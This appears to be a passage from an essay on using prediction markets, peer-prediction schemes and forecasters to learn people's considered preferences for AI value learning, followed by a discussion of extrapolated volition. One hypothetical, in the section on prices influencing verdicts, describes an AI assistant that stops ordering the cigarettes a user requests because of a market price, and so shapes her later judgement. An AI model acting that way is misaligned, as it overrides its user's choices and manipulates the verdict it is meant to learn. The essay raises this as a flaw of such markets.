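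Random audits are most useful for learning considered preferences when the judge is the person concerned. Suppose 2,000 smokers use the same AI assistant as Anna. The company could open a contract on each of them, draw 100 by lottery, and pay those 100 to spend a month with accurate figures and someone to discuss them with. Because the draw is random, the prices should be about as accurate for the other 1,900 as for the 100. If Anna were not drawn, her price would estimate what she would have said after the same month. It would not cover any reflection that the company couldn't arrange for the 100.

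This may not require bettors. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposes that a trusted moderator judge a small number of comments in an online discussion. A program would learn from these judgements and from readers' votes to predict how the moderator would judge the rest. This resembles a reward model, except that it learns mainly from a few careful judgements instead of many hasty ones. A program trained on the 100 smokers could likewise predict what the others would conclude. Betting would add something if people knew facts that weren't in the program's data, as Anna's sister might. They could bet against its predictions, and the company could examine the cases with the most disagreement, although these would no longer be a random sample.

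The organiser also has to decide how thoroughly the judge should investigate. In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting systems, imagines people predicting what a trusted judge will say in ten years about the economic benefits of a policy. He argues that the judge should learn roughly what the forecasters knew and check that their forecasts were well calibrated, but need not discover anything new. Suppose well-calibrated traders have settled on 70%. If the judge agrees, the contract pays 70 cents, as they expected. If the judge investigates until the answer is certain, the contract has a 70% chance of paying $1 and otherwise pays nothing. The average payout is still 70 cents, but the traders face more risk.

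This makes sense for saving money on judges, but it would defeat the purpose of Anna's contract. Her month of thought is valuable because it may lead her to ideas that neither she nor the traders have had. A judge who only read the traders' comments would be reporting what the traders think Anna would want. With a budget of 100 hours, a panel trying to find considered preferences would do better to spend 20 hours on each of five questions than one hour on each of 100.

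### Leaving the verdict to later generations

Another option is to have people who know more settle the bets later. Hanson illustrated this with Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, when most geologists still rejected it. Geologists came to accept it in the 1960s. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he was right, to be judged by a body of geologists a century later. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or accept his 20%. Wegener or his children could have sold the contracts at a profit once the evidence improved.

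Tying up money is already expensive for a 16-year contract, and over a century the cost becomes extreme. If savings earn 4% a year, a contract certain to pay a dollar in 100 years would trade at about 2 cents today. Hanson suggested betting with company shares instead of cash. A contract might pay one share if Wegener was right, and because the share keeps earning in the meantime, the wait costs traders much less. But a 50-year-old trader would still have to sell long before the verdict. She would have to forecast what a buyer in 2050 will believe, which depends partly on the eventual verdict and partly on fashion.

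Delaying the payout also keeps the worst outcomes out of the forecast. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee for the probability that their company will go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to reward accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt company can't pay, so the employee does best by answering zero. Similarly, a contract might pay out on whether people in 2126 are glad that their ancestors built a dangerous technology. Traders would have no reason to consider futures in which the technology left nobody to collect the money.

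For value learning, a bigger problem is that later judges may have different values as well as more knowledge. The geologists of the 1960s disagreed with those of 1915 mainly because they had better evidence, but moral and political opinions change for other reasons too. Suppose a contract pays $1 if most residents of Anna's town in 2046 approve of this year's ban on smoking in parks, and it trades at 80 cents. Traders might expect residents to have learned more about the effects of smoke, or they might expect smoking to have become so rare that hardly anyone is worse off under the ban. Only the first would be a step towards what today's residents would want if they knew more, but the price could be 80 cents in either case.

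Hanson limited his proposal to questions on which opinions converge as people study them, and thought the morality of abortion might not be one. His later post *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets* suggests betting on a future consensus, conditional on there being one. Such a contract on a moral question would partly resemble coherent extrapolated volition, which also acts only where people's wishes agree. But a consensus can form because the dissenters died or stopped speaking up, and somebody has to decide who is qualified to declare it. Hanson expected "some politics and corruption" over that choice.

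### Paying people for giving matching answers

Organisers can avoid both judges and delays by comparing people's answers with each other. The simplest version comes from a computer game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004, in which two players see the same picture and score points if they label it with the same word. This works for a picture of a dog, but Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should just type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the difference. Players are forecasting the most common answer. If people earned money for agreeing about what Anna would want on reflection, her sister would earn more by repeating what everyone says about smokers than by reporting what she knows about Anna.

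Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in 2005. The organiser uses one person's answer to forecast someone else's, and rewards the first person according to how accurate the forecast is. A reviewer who likes a research paper, for example, has reason to think that the next reviewer is more likely than usual to like it too. This lets the organiser set the rewards so that an honest answer earns the most if others are honest, but the organiser must know in advance how common each opinion is and how a person's own opinion changes their expectations of others.

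The Bayesian truth serum, published by the psychologist Drazen Prelec in 2004, gets some of this information from the participants. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Suppose 1,000 residents say whether they would support the park ban on reflection. On average they predict that 30% will say yes, but 40% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.30), or 0.29, and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.70), or −0.15. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

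The method rewards answers that are more common than people expected. A supporter has reason to expect her answer to be one of these, since she treats her opinion as a sign that support is widespread, while opponents treat theirs as a sign that it isn't. This reasoning requires everyone to start with the same expectations about the town, but Lehmann notes that in real surveys people often start with very different ones. *Collective Revelation* explains that the method can even cover pure tastes, such as red or white wine, if each person's taste is like an independent coin toss and everyone knows the odds. Moral views spread through families and friendships, so the assumption of independence is doubtful for the questions a value learner would ask.

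Most experiments on the truth serum have told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. According to Lehmann, they therefore mainly test this announcement. In one of them, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. People said 77% when the donation was hypothetical and gave 44% when it was real. Those who heard the announcement before answering the hypothetical question said 47%. The announcement works a little like the classifier that Krajbich and colleagues used, which encouraged honesty even though it may have guessed no better than chance. It could help an interviewer find out what Anna wants now, but neither the announcement nor the score makes her think for a month before she answers.

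Paying people when their reports agree can also make them less honest. Xi Alice Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game for many rounds and showed them what each combination of reports would earn. The players soon settled on false reports that paid better than the truth, while players paid a fixed amount were more honest. The experiment's conditions were unfavorable to peer prediction, because honesty took no effort and players had plenty of time to learn to coordinate.

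Hanson argues in *Surprising Popularity* that the general danger is that people paid for matching answers want to join the largest group that can coordinate, and report the truth only if that is the easiest way to do so. For example, someone who knows from legal history that a state's official capital isn't the city listed in reference books should still name the listed city. If organisers repeat the question every day, the safest answer is yesterday's. Hanson suggests making coordination harder by putting people in separate rooms and asking unusual questions at random times.

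A comment quoted under the post describes a different weakness. Suppose 10% of people believe that homeopathy cures cancer and know that they are a minority, while everyone else thinks that only 2% believe it. The average prediction is then about 3%. The false answer is far more popular than predicted, so it scores well. A moral view that a minority kept to itself would also score well, whether or not more people would accept it on reflection.

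The most encouraging results come from reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting the answers of a separate group. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people. Those paid for matching a group of expert forecasters were more accurate than those not paid for accuracy, and about as accurate as those paid according to the true outcomes. However, participants probably expected the experts to be close to the truth. There may be no group that everybody expects to be right about what Anna would want after a month's thought.

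### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combined agreement payments with a market. Applied to the question of whether Anna would decide to quit after a month's thought, their design works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with anything they know privately, and reports a probability.
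2. After each report, a random draw ends the market with a small probability. If this probability is 4%, the market lasts for 25 traders on average.
3. The last trader's forecast, r, takes the place of the true answer. Someone who moved the forecast from p to q receives b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].
4. The last few traders receive a flat fee instead.

The formula is the logarithmic scoring rule with the last trader's forecast in place of a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose b is $100 and Ben moves the forecast from 50% to 70%. If the last trader reports 80%, Ben receives $16.70. If the last trader reports 40%, Ben loses $17.20. Ben does best by reporting what he expects the last forecast to be.

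If everyone else is honest, Ben's best guess of the last forecast is the probability he believes now. The last trader will have seen his report and all the later ones, and so will know everything he knows and more. Ben can't tell in advance whether the extra information will push the forecast up or down, because if he could, he would already have changed his mind.

The flat fee removes a temptation to exaggerate. The formula pays more when two traders roughly agree and are both confident than when they agree exactly but are unsure. If the very next trader decided Ben's payment, he could gain by overstating his forecast and so making her more confident. When many others report in between, their information leaves his exaggeration with little effect on the last forecast. If each later trader has a clue about Anna that points to the right answer 80% of the time, then by the formula that Srinivasan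 and colleagues derive, 21 such traders are enough to keep Ben from shifting his expectation of the last forecast by more than one percentage point. If the clues are right 70% of the time, it takes 45 traders, and few people have that many acquaintances who each know something different about their attitude to smoking. At 60%, it takes 149.

The proof assumes that traders reason perfectly, don't mind risk, start from the same beliefs, and know all this about each other. Each trader's clue must be neither nearly worthless nor nearly conclusive. The clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed, which is the hardest condition to meet here. If traders who have never met Anna all rely on the same mistaken idea about smokers, the last trader will share it, and everyone who expressed it will profit. In an ordinary prediction market, they would eventually lose money on it. The proof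 also assumes that there is a true answer, but there may not be one if Anna's conclusion would depend on which argument she heard first.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that traders earn nothing if they all repeat the same forecast, because none of them improves on the previous one. This is better protection than simply paying people for agreeing offers, but the first trader to reach a common guess still profits. Suppose everyone expects the market to end at 90% because a famous doctor has said that all smokers secretly want to quit. The trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 90% receives $36.80. Later traders earn nothing by repeating 90%, but would lose money by reporting anything else.

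The organiser could instead have trusted people go last, and traders would then be forecasting those people's opinions. Srinivasan and colleagues consider experiments the most important next step. After reviewing the field, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was still too weak to recommend any such mechanism for science, policy or business.

### Settling the bet by counting evidence

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) wanted payouts to depend on something people could inspect, not only on other people's beliefs. Traders can submit evidence as well as bets. In their main example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at a task, and a piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer.

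The market closes once it has collected a set number of pieces. If θᵢ is the share of the evidence that supports option i, a lottery declares that option the winner with probability

e^(θᵢ/τ) / (e^(θ₁/τ) + e^(θ₂/τ) + …)

The organiser chooses τ, known as the temperature. A low temperature makes the best-supported option very likely to win, but also gives traders more reason to hold back evidence that would hurt their bets. Suppose the market on Anna closes after 100 pieces, each of which supports either quitting or smoking:

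| Temperature | Chance that "quit" wins with 60 pieces in favour | Chance with all 100 in favour | Most that someone with 10 pieces can shift the chance by withholding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 88% | over 99% | 46 points |
| **1** | 55% | 73% | 5 points |

At the higher temperature, withholding evidence achieves little, but even unanimous evidence can justify a price of at most 73 cents. Hossain and colleagues answer that people who want to know which option is best can look at the evidence and treat the lottery only as a way to pay traders.

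People can also earn money for evidence without betting on either side. The parameter b, which sets the size of payouts, falls as good evidence accumulates, and whoever supplied the evidence receives the resulting difference in payouts. If a submission lowers b from $100 to $90 while the price is 50 cents, it earns $6.93 whichever side wins. If the price is already 95 cents, it earns about $2 on average. This could reward a doctor who knows a lot about smokers and doesn't want to gamble, but it could also reward an acquaintance for publishing Anna's private messages.

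Counting evidence makes sense for comparing language models, because the model that answers more test questions correctly is better on that test. Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a post from the company where some of the researchers work, accepts that the gap between evidence and answer is wider elsewhere. For example, somebody still has to decide what a set of replication studies shows overall. The gap is wider still for considered preferences. Anna might read 60 reasons to quit smoking and 40 to continue, and find that one of the 40 matters more to her than all the rest.

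Someone also has to reject false, irrelevant and duplicate evidence. Hossain and colleagues chose a language model for this because traders would approve whatever helped their own bets. A trader who disputes a decision can put up money and write a counter-argument, and forfeits the money if the model doesn't reverse the decision. They admit that the model remains a single point of failure. The market was supposed to teach an AI what people value, but another AI would decide which considerations count, and traders would learn to forecast its decisions.

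### Swaying the judge

Whenever a person's verdict settles a bet, traders can profit by changing the verdict instead of predicting it. Random audits increase the temptation, because multiplying payouts by 20 also multiplies what a trader could gain by bribing the judge once the panel has drawn a question. Organisers can keep the members of a panel secret, but everyone knows that Anna will judge the contract on her own considered preference. A trader who had bet that she would decide to quit could send her pictures of diseased lungs throughout her month of reflection, or pay her to say so. She could also have Ben place a bet for her and then give the answer that wins it.

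Attempts to persuade a judge can be helpful. Gooen expects forecasters to share what they know because they think it supports their side, and Anna would benefit from hearing good arguments. But a trader earns just as much from a misleading argument if it persuades her. In the choice-blindness experiments, people argued sincerely for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier, so a month of one-sided messages might well change someone's conclusion.

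Large markets already have trouble with disputed verdicts. Gensyn describes a 2025 market on the exchange Polymarket about whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit, with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Over nine days of disputes the answer changed from yes to no. Holders of a cryptocurrency token settled it in a vote weighted by how many tokens each person held. People disagreed about the suit even though they had photographs of it, and they will find it harder to agree on whether somebody has reflected properly.

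Hanson's remedy is to make judges bet on their own verdicts. A different, better-paid group might judge the same question again much later, and traders could bet on its verdict in an "appeals" market. Organisers would spend part of the first judges' fee on contracts that pay only if the later group agrees with them. A bribe would then have to exceed what the judges expected to lose on those contracts. The judges would also have a reason to give the verdict they expect the later group to reach, even if they disagree with it.

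### Prices that influence the verdict

Traders can influence a judge through the price alone. Suppose 1,000 residents will vote on the park ban after a weekend of study, and a contract pays $1 if most of them favour it. Three hundred will favour the ban regardless of the price, and 300 will oppose it. The other 400 find the question difficult and look up the price, reasoning that the traders must know something. If the price is above 50 cents, they vote for the ban, which wins by 700 to 300. If it is below 50 cents, they vote against the ban, which loses by the same margin. A price near $1 or near zero would therefore be an accurate forecast.

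In this town, whoever moves the price first can decide the result. With b at $100, Ben could spend $22.30 to raise the price from 50 to 60 cents. If nobody moved it back, the ban would win and his 40.5 contracts would pay $40.50. Other traders would normally correct the price, but here they would profit by joining him. Afterwards the market would appear to have forecast the residents' considered judgement correctly.

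The organiser could hide the price from the residents until they had voted, as courts keep jurors away from news reports. The residents could still read the traders' arguments, which would preserve much of the useful information. Hiding the price is possible for a weekend but not for a contract that runs for 20 years, because the future judges will grow up seeing it.

An AI that acts on the price can have the same effect even if the judge never sees the price. Suppose Anna's assistant sees a price of 85 cents on the contract that pays out if she decides to quit after a month of reflection, and it stops adding cigarettes to her shopping order. She complains at first, but her cravings fade within a few weeks. At the end of the month she says she wants to stay a non-smoker, and the contract pays out. If the price had been 15 cents, the assistant would have kept ordering cigarettes, and she might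 have decided that she enjoyed them too much to stop.

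## Markets and surveys compared in experiments

Nobody seems to have run a market on what people would conclude after long reflection. But researchers have compared market prices with the traders' own stated beliefs, used markets to rank product designs, and paid a small crowd to predict what one careful researcher would conclude. These experiments test only parts of the idea, because most of their questions were about facts or consumer tastes.

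### Market prices against the traders' own reports

Prediction markets have often forecast elections better than opinion polls. But traders usually differ from poll respondents. They choose to take part, they see each other's offers, and the market combines their opinions differently from a poll. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed most of these differences by collecting prices and stated beliefs from the same people. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency.

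The team randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a market on 113 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a certain date. Before each order, traders had to state the probability of the event on a scale from 0 to 100. They competed for places on a leaderboard, and those who traded on at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card however well they did. They made about 37,000 trades. The traders seem to have taken their probability estimates seriously, since only 16% of their orders would have lost money on average if those estimates were right.

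The researchers combined the reports in three steps, using settings they had chosen from an earlier year's data:

1. Keep only the most recent fifth of the reports on a question, because older ones miss the latest news.
2. Give each person a weight from 0.1 to 1 for accuracy on questions that have already resolved, and raise it to the fourth power. Someone with a weight of 0.5 then counts one-sixteenth as much as the best forecaster.
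3. Move the weighted average, p, away from 50% by replacing it with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). An average of 70% becomes 84%. If several people have different reasons to expect an event, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.5.

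| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| **Simple average of all reports** | 0.283 |
| **Recent reports only** | 0.249 |
| **Recent reports, weighted by past accuracy** | 0.217 |
| **All three steps** | 0.210 |
| **Market price** | 0.227 |
| **Average of the price and the three-step forecast** | 0.210 |

The three-step forecast's score was about 7.5% lower (better) than the market's, a difference that could easily be luck. Averaging the forecast with the market price gave the same score, but its advantage over the price alone was more consistent and was statistically significant. The traders' reports therefore contained information that their trades had not put into the price. It is less clear whether the price contained information missing from the reports, because adding the price did not improve the reports' average score.

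Reports did best against prices when an answer was a long way off. In the first half of the time a question was open, reports scored 0.232 and prices 0.271, where lower is better. In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, at 0.185 against 0.191. Reports also did better against prices when few people were trading and the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wide. The researchers estimate that with almost no gap, reports overtake prices when the answer is about three months away. With a gap of 20 percentage points, reports are at least as good at almost any distance. A contract on Anna's later opinion would probably have few traders and a distant payout, so an organiser might learn more by asking Anna's sister for a probability than by waiting for the sister to trade.

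The experiment doesn't show that a survey could replace a market entirely, because traders saw the latest price and the best offers before stating their beliefs. Dana and colleagues consider this a strength because it gave both methods the same information. But it also meant that traders could base their stated beliefs partly on the market. The traders were also unusual, since seventy per cent had postgraduate training and they had no reason to lie.

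The result also does not support surveys that ask people what they want. The traders were reporting beliefs about events, and researchers could weight those reports by past accuracy only because earlier questions had resolved. Without the weighting, the recent reports scored worse than the market price. To weight opinions about considered preferences in the same way, researchers would first need a set of questions that people had already thought through, with conclusions to check earlier opinions against.

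### Trading shares in product designs

Companies often want to know which designs people would like before making any of them. In *Securities Trading of Concepts (STOC)*, Dahan, Kim and colleagues (2011) tried to find out by having people trade shares in the designs. Each trader starts with some cash and some shares, and tries to end up with the most valuable portfolio. Trading usually lasts 20 to 30 minutes and stops at a random moment. The organisers then value the shares at the closing price or, in later versions, at the average price over the session.

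Because no outside event settles these bets, traders do well by anticipating each other, as in the schemes that pay people for matching answers. Dahan and colleagues compare this to the newspaper contests that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. Such a market is attractive for value learning because it can cover options that will never exist.

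The researchers ran eleven markets with 16 to 62 traders each, most of them business students. The markets covered designs for bicycle pumps, laptop bags, cars and video games. In four markets on the same eight cars, market prices agreed well with an online test of which cars people preferred when cost was left out (correlations of 0.72 to 0.97). When the online test took the cars' prices into account, the correlations fell to between −0.10 and 0.31. The traders apparently priced the cars by how attractive they were and gave little thought to who could afford them.

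None of the four markets predicted how many of each car Americans bought over the following six years. The best correlation, 0.52, came from the only market in which the organisers had drawn attention to the cars' prices. Surveys that included prices had correlations of 0.42 to 0.63. With only eight cars, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance, so these figures don't show that surveys predict sales any better. For a value learner, the failure may not matter much, because sales depend on people's budgets as well as their wishes.

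The laptop bags provided a better test, because other students had already spent real money on them in a simulated shop. Prices matched those purchases closely when traders saw pictures of the bags, but not at all when traders saw the same bags described in a table. Market prices can evidently be sensitive to presentation, the same problem that makes people distrust surveys.

For the video games, Dahan and colleagues asked traders beforehand which games they preferred and which they thought the others preferred. They answered by dividing 100 points among the games. The table compares these answers with market prices:

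| Correlation between | 35 students, games by their own class | 55 students, games by another class | 58 students, games by their own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prices and guesses about others' preferences** | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| **Prices and traders' own preferences** | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| **Guesses about others and traders' own preferences** | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Prices tracked traders' beliefs about other people's preferences more closely than traders' own preferences, as expected from the payment rule. The difference was tiny in the first market and large only in the third. Beliefs and preferences are hard to separate because people tend to assume that others share their tastes. In individual trades, people also tended to overpay for games they liked and to accept too little for games they disliked. Traders who were good at guessing the group's preferences relied more on their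 own views, while poor guessers followed the market.

Averaging people's guesses about each other was a better way to find out what the group preferred than trading in all three cases (bottom row of the table). Asking people directly what they preferred would, of course, have worked better still. The guesses may have an unfair advantage, because the same people answered both questions in the same format and may have given similar answers out of habit. Even so, trading seems to have lost some of the information people brought to it. In a survey after the car markets, most traders said they had relied more on what was happening in the game than on their own preferences.

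Prices also depend heavily on who trades. The two groups of students in the first two columns traded shares in the same eight games, but their preferences had a correlation of only 0.02, so their prices hardly agreed either. These markets paid traders only for anticipating one another. Paying them according to an outside group's judgment would give them a reason to think about that group.

Participants enjoyed trading. Of 63 executives and engineers who tried both methods, 90% preferred it to filling in a survey, as did 85% of 113 business students. This could make recruiting people cheaper, but half an hour of trading did not change their preferences, apart from anything they picked up from the prices.

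### Predicting what a researcher will conclude

*Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small project that paid forecasters to predict what somebody would conclude after looking into a question. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in non-fiction books, picked ten claims from a history of European industrialisation and added one about the book's overall reliability. One claim was that Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim, initially estimating how likely she would think it was after much more research.

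Nineteen forecasters then predicted what she would say about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. Most came from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting, with links to the effective altruism movement. Each gave a spread of probabilities, and the organisers paid them according to how much they improved on the group's average forecast. As in the audit schemes, the forecasters did not know which claims she would draw at random. She researched eight claims in the six hours she had.

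The organisers used a logarithmic score, on which zero is perfect. The forecasters' combined prediction averaged −0.5, roughly like giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates averaged about −4, roughly like giving it a 5% chance. Her first answers were a poor guide to her later ones, and the forecasters predicted the later ones much better.

The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to forecast considered judgements, but the contest was uneven because the forecasters could do their own research and she had only three minutes. She also read the sources they had found before reaching her conclusions. The organisers had removed the forecasters' opinions and predictions, but the choice of sources may still have influenced her. The organisers showed her everything afterwards, and she didn't change any of her conclusions.

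The organisers later repeated the exercise with workers from an online platform, who received about $15 an hour and a chance of a $35 bonus. Their combined score was also about −4. On another measure, based only on her central estimate, they did worse than her first guesses. The workers had less experience and put in less effort, and the organisers warn against reading too much into the comparison. The two groups' margins of error overlapped for most of the experiment.

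The first group may also have known more about the judge. Van Nostrand had published many similar reviews, and people in overlapping circles were more likely to have read them. An online worker might have judged the history correctly without knowing how much evidence she requires to believe something. If so, Anna would have a reason to prefer her sister's forecasts to those of strangers, but the project didn't test whether familiarity with the judge made the difference.

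Counting the value of everyone's time, a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than having Van Nostrand research the claim herself. The organisers estimated that a dollar spent on forecasters bought about 73% as much information as a dollar spent on her. But most of the improvement came from the first two predictions, so a much smaller group might have done nearly as well for much less money.

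Even if forecasting is better value for money, predicting the researcher's conclusions about history is easier in one way than predicting somebody's values. A forecaster who found out what French wages were before the Industrial Revolution could expect her to find the same figures. Forecasters can also look up the risks of smoking, but no archive records how much Anna would care about them after a month's thought.

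### AI forecasters in late 2026

Human forecasters may soon matter little to the cost calculation. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems, or bots, in its tournament. It chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that when an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(their probability / the professionals' probability), so a negative score means the professionals did better.

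In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20 points against the professionals. If the professionals had given 60% to an event that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots had given it 49%. By spring 2026 the gap had shrunk to 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, which is practically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

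Other comparisons had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports the first AI win in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had matched superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on newer questions.

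Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. In *Not So Fast*, it says that language models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though it admits that the sample is small. It also objects that the forecasts of an AI that relies on market prices will change whenever those prices do. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction platforms, where forecasters receive the current price. None of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, human or machine, had demonstrably beaten that price by August. Matching a superforecaster on these questions may therefore take little more than copying the price, and there will be no existing market price to copy for Anna's considered preferences.

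AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people at answering ordinary questions about public events, and they are far cheaper. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post by Scott Alexander, describes a forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. At that price, individual forecasts for 2,000 smokers would cost a company $16,000. Machine traders could also keep prices up to date in markets that would otherwise have one or two bettors, and bet against anyone who tried to push a price away from the evidence.

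Questions about considered preferences, though, are usually conditional, such as what Anna would say if she spent a month thinking. The same blogger reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

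Alexander also asks whether an AI could answer questions that no market can settle, since nobody has to pay it for being right. It could estimate what Anna would want if she spent a month thinking, even though she never will, but it would be hard to know whether to believe the estimate. To test forecasts of cause and effect, the institute uses Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and watch what happens. They can't do this with a person, so the nearest equivalent is an audit of randomly chosen smokers.

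A good record on public events is weak evidence that forecasters can predict how people's values would change after reflection. Alexander notes that leading human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. Ordinary forecasting methods may also fail for changes in values, and forecasters would receive much less feedback about them.

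Using more machines wouldn't necessarily help. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. Many of the extra bots were weak, but more of their mistakes would probably have cancelled out if they had been independent. Bots that use the same few language models and search the same news are likely to make the same mistakes. A market that pays out on the last trader's forecast would reward them for those shared mistakes.

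Machines also lack some private information. Anna's sister may remember that Anna gave up smoking for a year and was miserable, which a news search won't find. An AI assistant that has talked to Anna every day might have this information, but it could then make its own forecast without a market. Somebody still has to collect real verdicts from people who have done the thinking to find out which forecasters are reliable, and less expensive forecasts don't shorten the month Anna would need to reach hers.

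## From present preferences to preferences on reflection

Somebody has to decide how Anna should spend her month of reflection, including what she reads, whom she talks to and when she has thought for long enough. Neither a scan of her present preferences nor a market on her later opinion settles these questions.

### The choices inside an extrapolation

According to Arbital, Yudkowsky would extrapolate a person in three directions: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and understanding themselves better, perhaps with more self-control. In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect your friend would have asked for it if they had known there was no orange juice. Your friend lacks only one fact, and it's fairly obvious how knowing it would change their request.

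Anna's month of reflection is harder to specify. She could study survival statistics, photographs of diseased lungs, or interviews with people who quit and still miss it, all of which could be accurate. She could discuss them with her sister, a support group for ex-smokers, or the colleagues she smokes with. A month might be too short to get past her first reactions, but after ten years she might be a very different person.

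Even the order of the arguments can matter. Suppose Anna's view runs from 0 (keep smoking) to 100 (quit), and she starts at 50. She hears two arguments for quitting and two for smoking. An argument against the side she currently favours moves her 5 points, and any other argument moves her 20. She ends at 80 if she hears both arguments for quitting first, and at 20 if she hears both arguments for smoking first.

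| Order of arguments | Her view after each one |
|---|---|
| **Quit, quit, smoke, smoke** | 70, 90, 85, **80** |
| **Quit, smoke, quit, smoke** | 70, 65, 85, **80** |
| **Smoke, quit, smoke, quit** | 30, 35, 15, **20** |
| **Smoke, smoke, quit, quit** | 30, 10, 15, **20** |

She hears the same four arguments every time, but the first one determines where she ends up. Averaging over all six orders gives 50, which is where she started. An excellent scan might reveal her starting point and perhaps even how stubborn she is. A computer could then work out every row of the table, but somebody would still have to choose one.

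Arbital would have an AI leave such disagreements alone, as with pizza toppings. If extrapolated wishes agree on nothing, the designers have probably extrapolated in a silly way and should rethink their method. But Arbital warns them against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably have the best-hidden flaws. Designers who kept rearranging Anna's arguments until the answer looked sensible would also be replacing her opinion of smoking with their own.

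### What a fully informed Anna would want

Philosophers have discussed extrapolation of this kind since at least the 1870s, when Henry Sidgwick connected a person's good with what they would desire if they foresaw all the consequences of their options. Full-information accounts hold that a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant about the lives they could lead. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this approach is unworkable. An article co-written by crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, sets out four of Sobel's objections and discusses whether they also count against CEV when applied to a single person.

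One objection is that there are too many advisers. A fully informed Anna at 30 might recommend the cigarettes, and a fully informed Anna at 70 might not. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a rule for weighing one's wishes against the other's.

Two more objections start from the claim that some lives can be judged only by living them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses first kisses as an example. Nobody can compare all the first kisses they might have had, because after the first one they have already been kissed. An adviser could try to avoid this problem by living each life in turn, forgetting it before the next, and remembering them all at the end. But remembering a life alongside a thousand others may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad.

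The last objection is that an adviser who had known perfection might consider Anna's ordinary life hardly worth living, much as someone might dread life after a severe brain injury. Such an adviser could recommend death to a person who is quite content.

In reply, crazy88's article suggests a kind of parliament, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. A computer would simulate many versions of Anna, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and some of them would vote and make deals on her behalf. This gives a way to combine the advisers without any version having to live more than one life. But it doesn't answer the last objection, and no member can compare her own life with all the others from experience. Also, if most of Anna's possible lives would drive her insane, most members of a parliament chosen at random would be insane too.

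The rules for making deals also matter. In Bostrom's original version, each member has an equal chance of deciding everything if the talks fail. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt the others. Suppose one version of Anna in 100 hates the other 99, and could do them 100 times as much harm as any of the others could do them good. If the talks fail, the others can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 each. They would do better to let her have everything she wants short of hurting them, which leaves them with zero. Yudkowsky agreed that this was enough reason to reject the rule.

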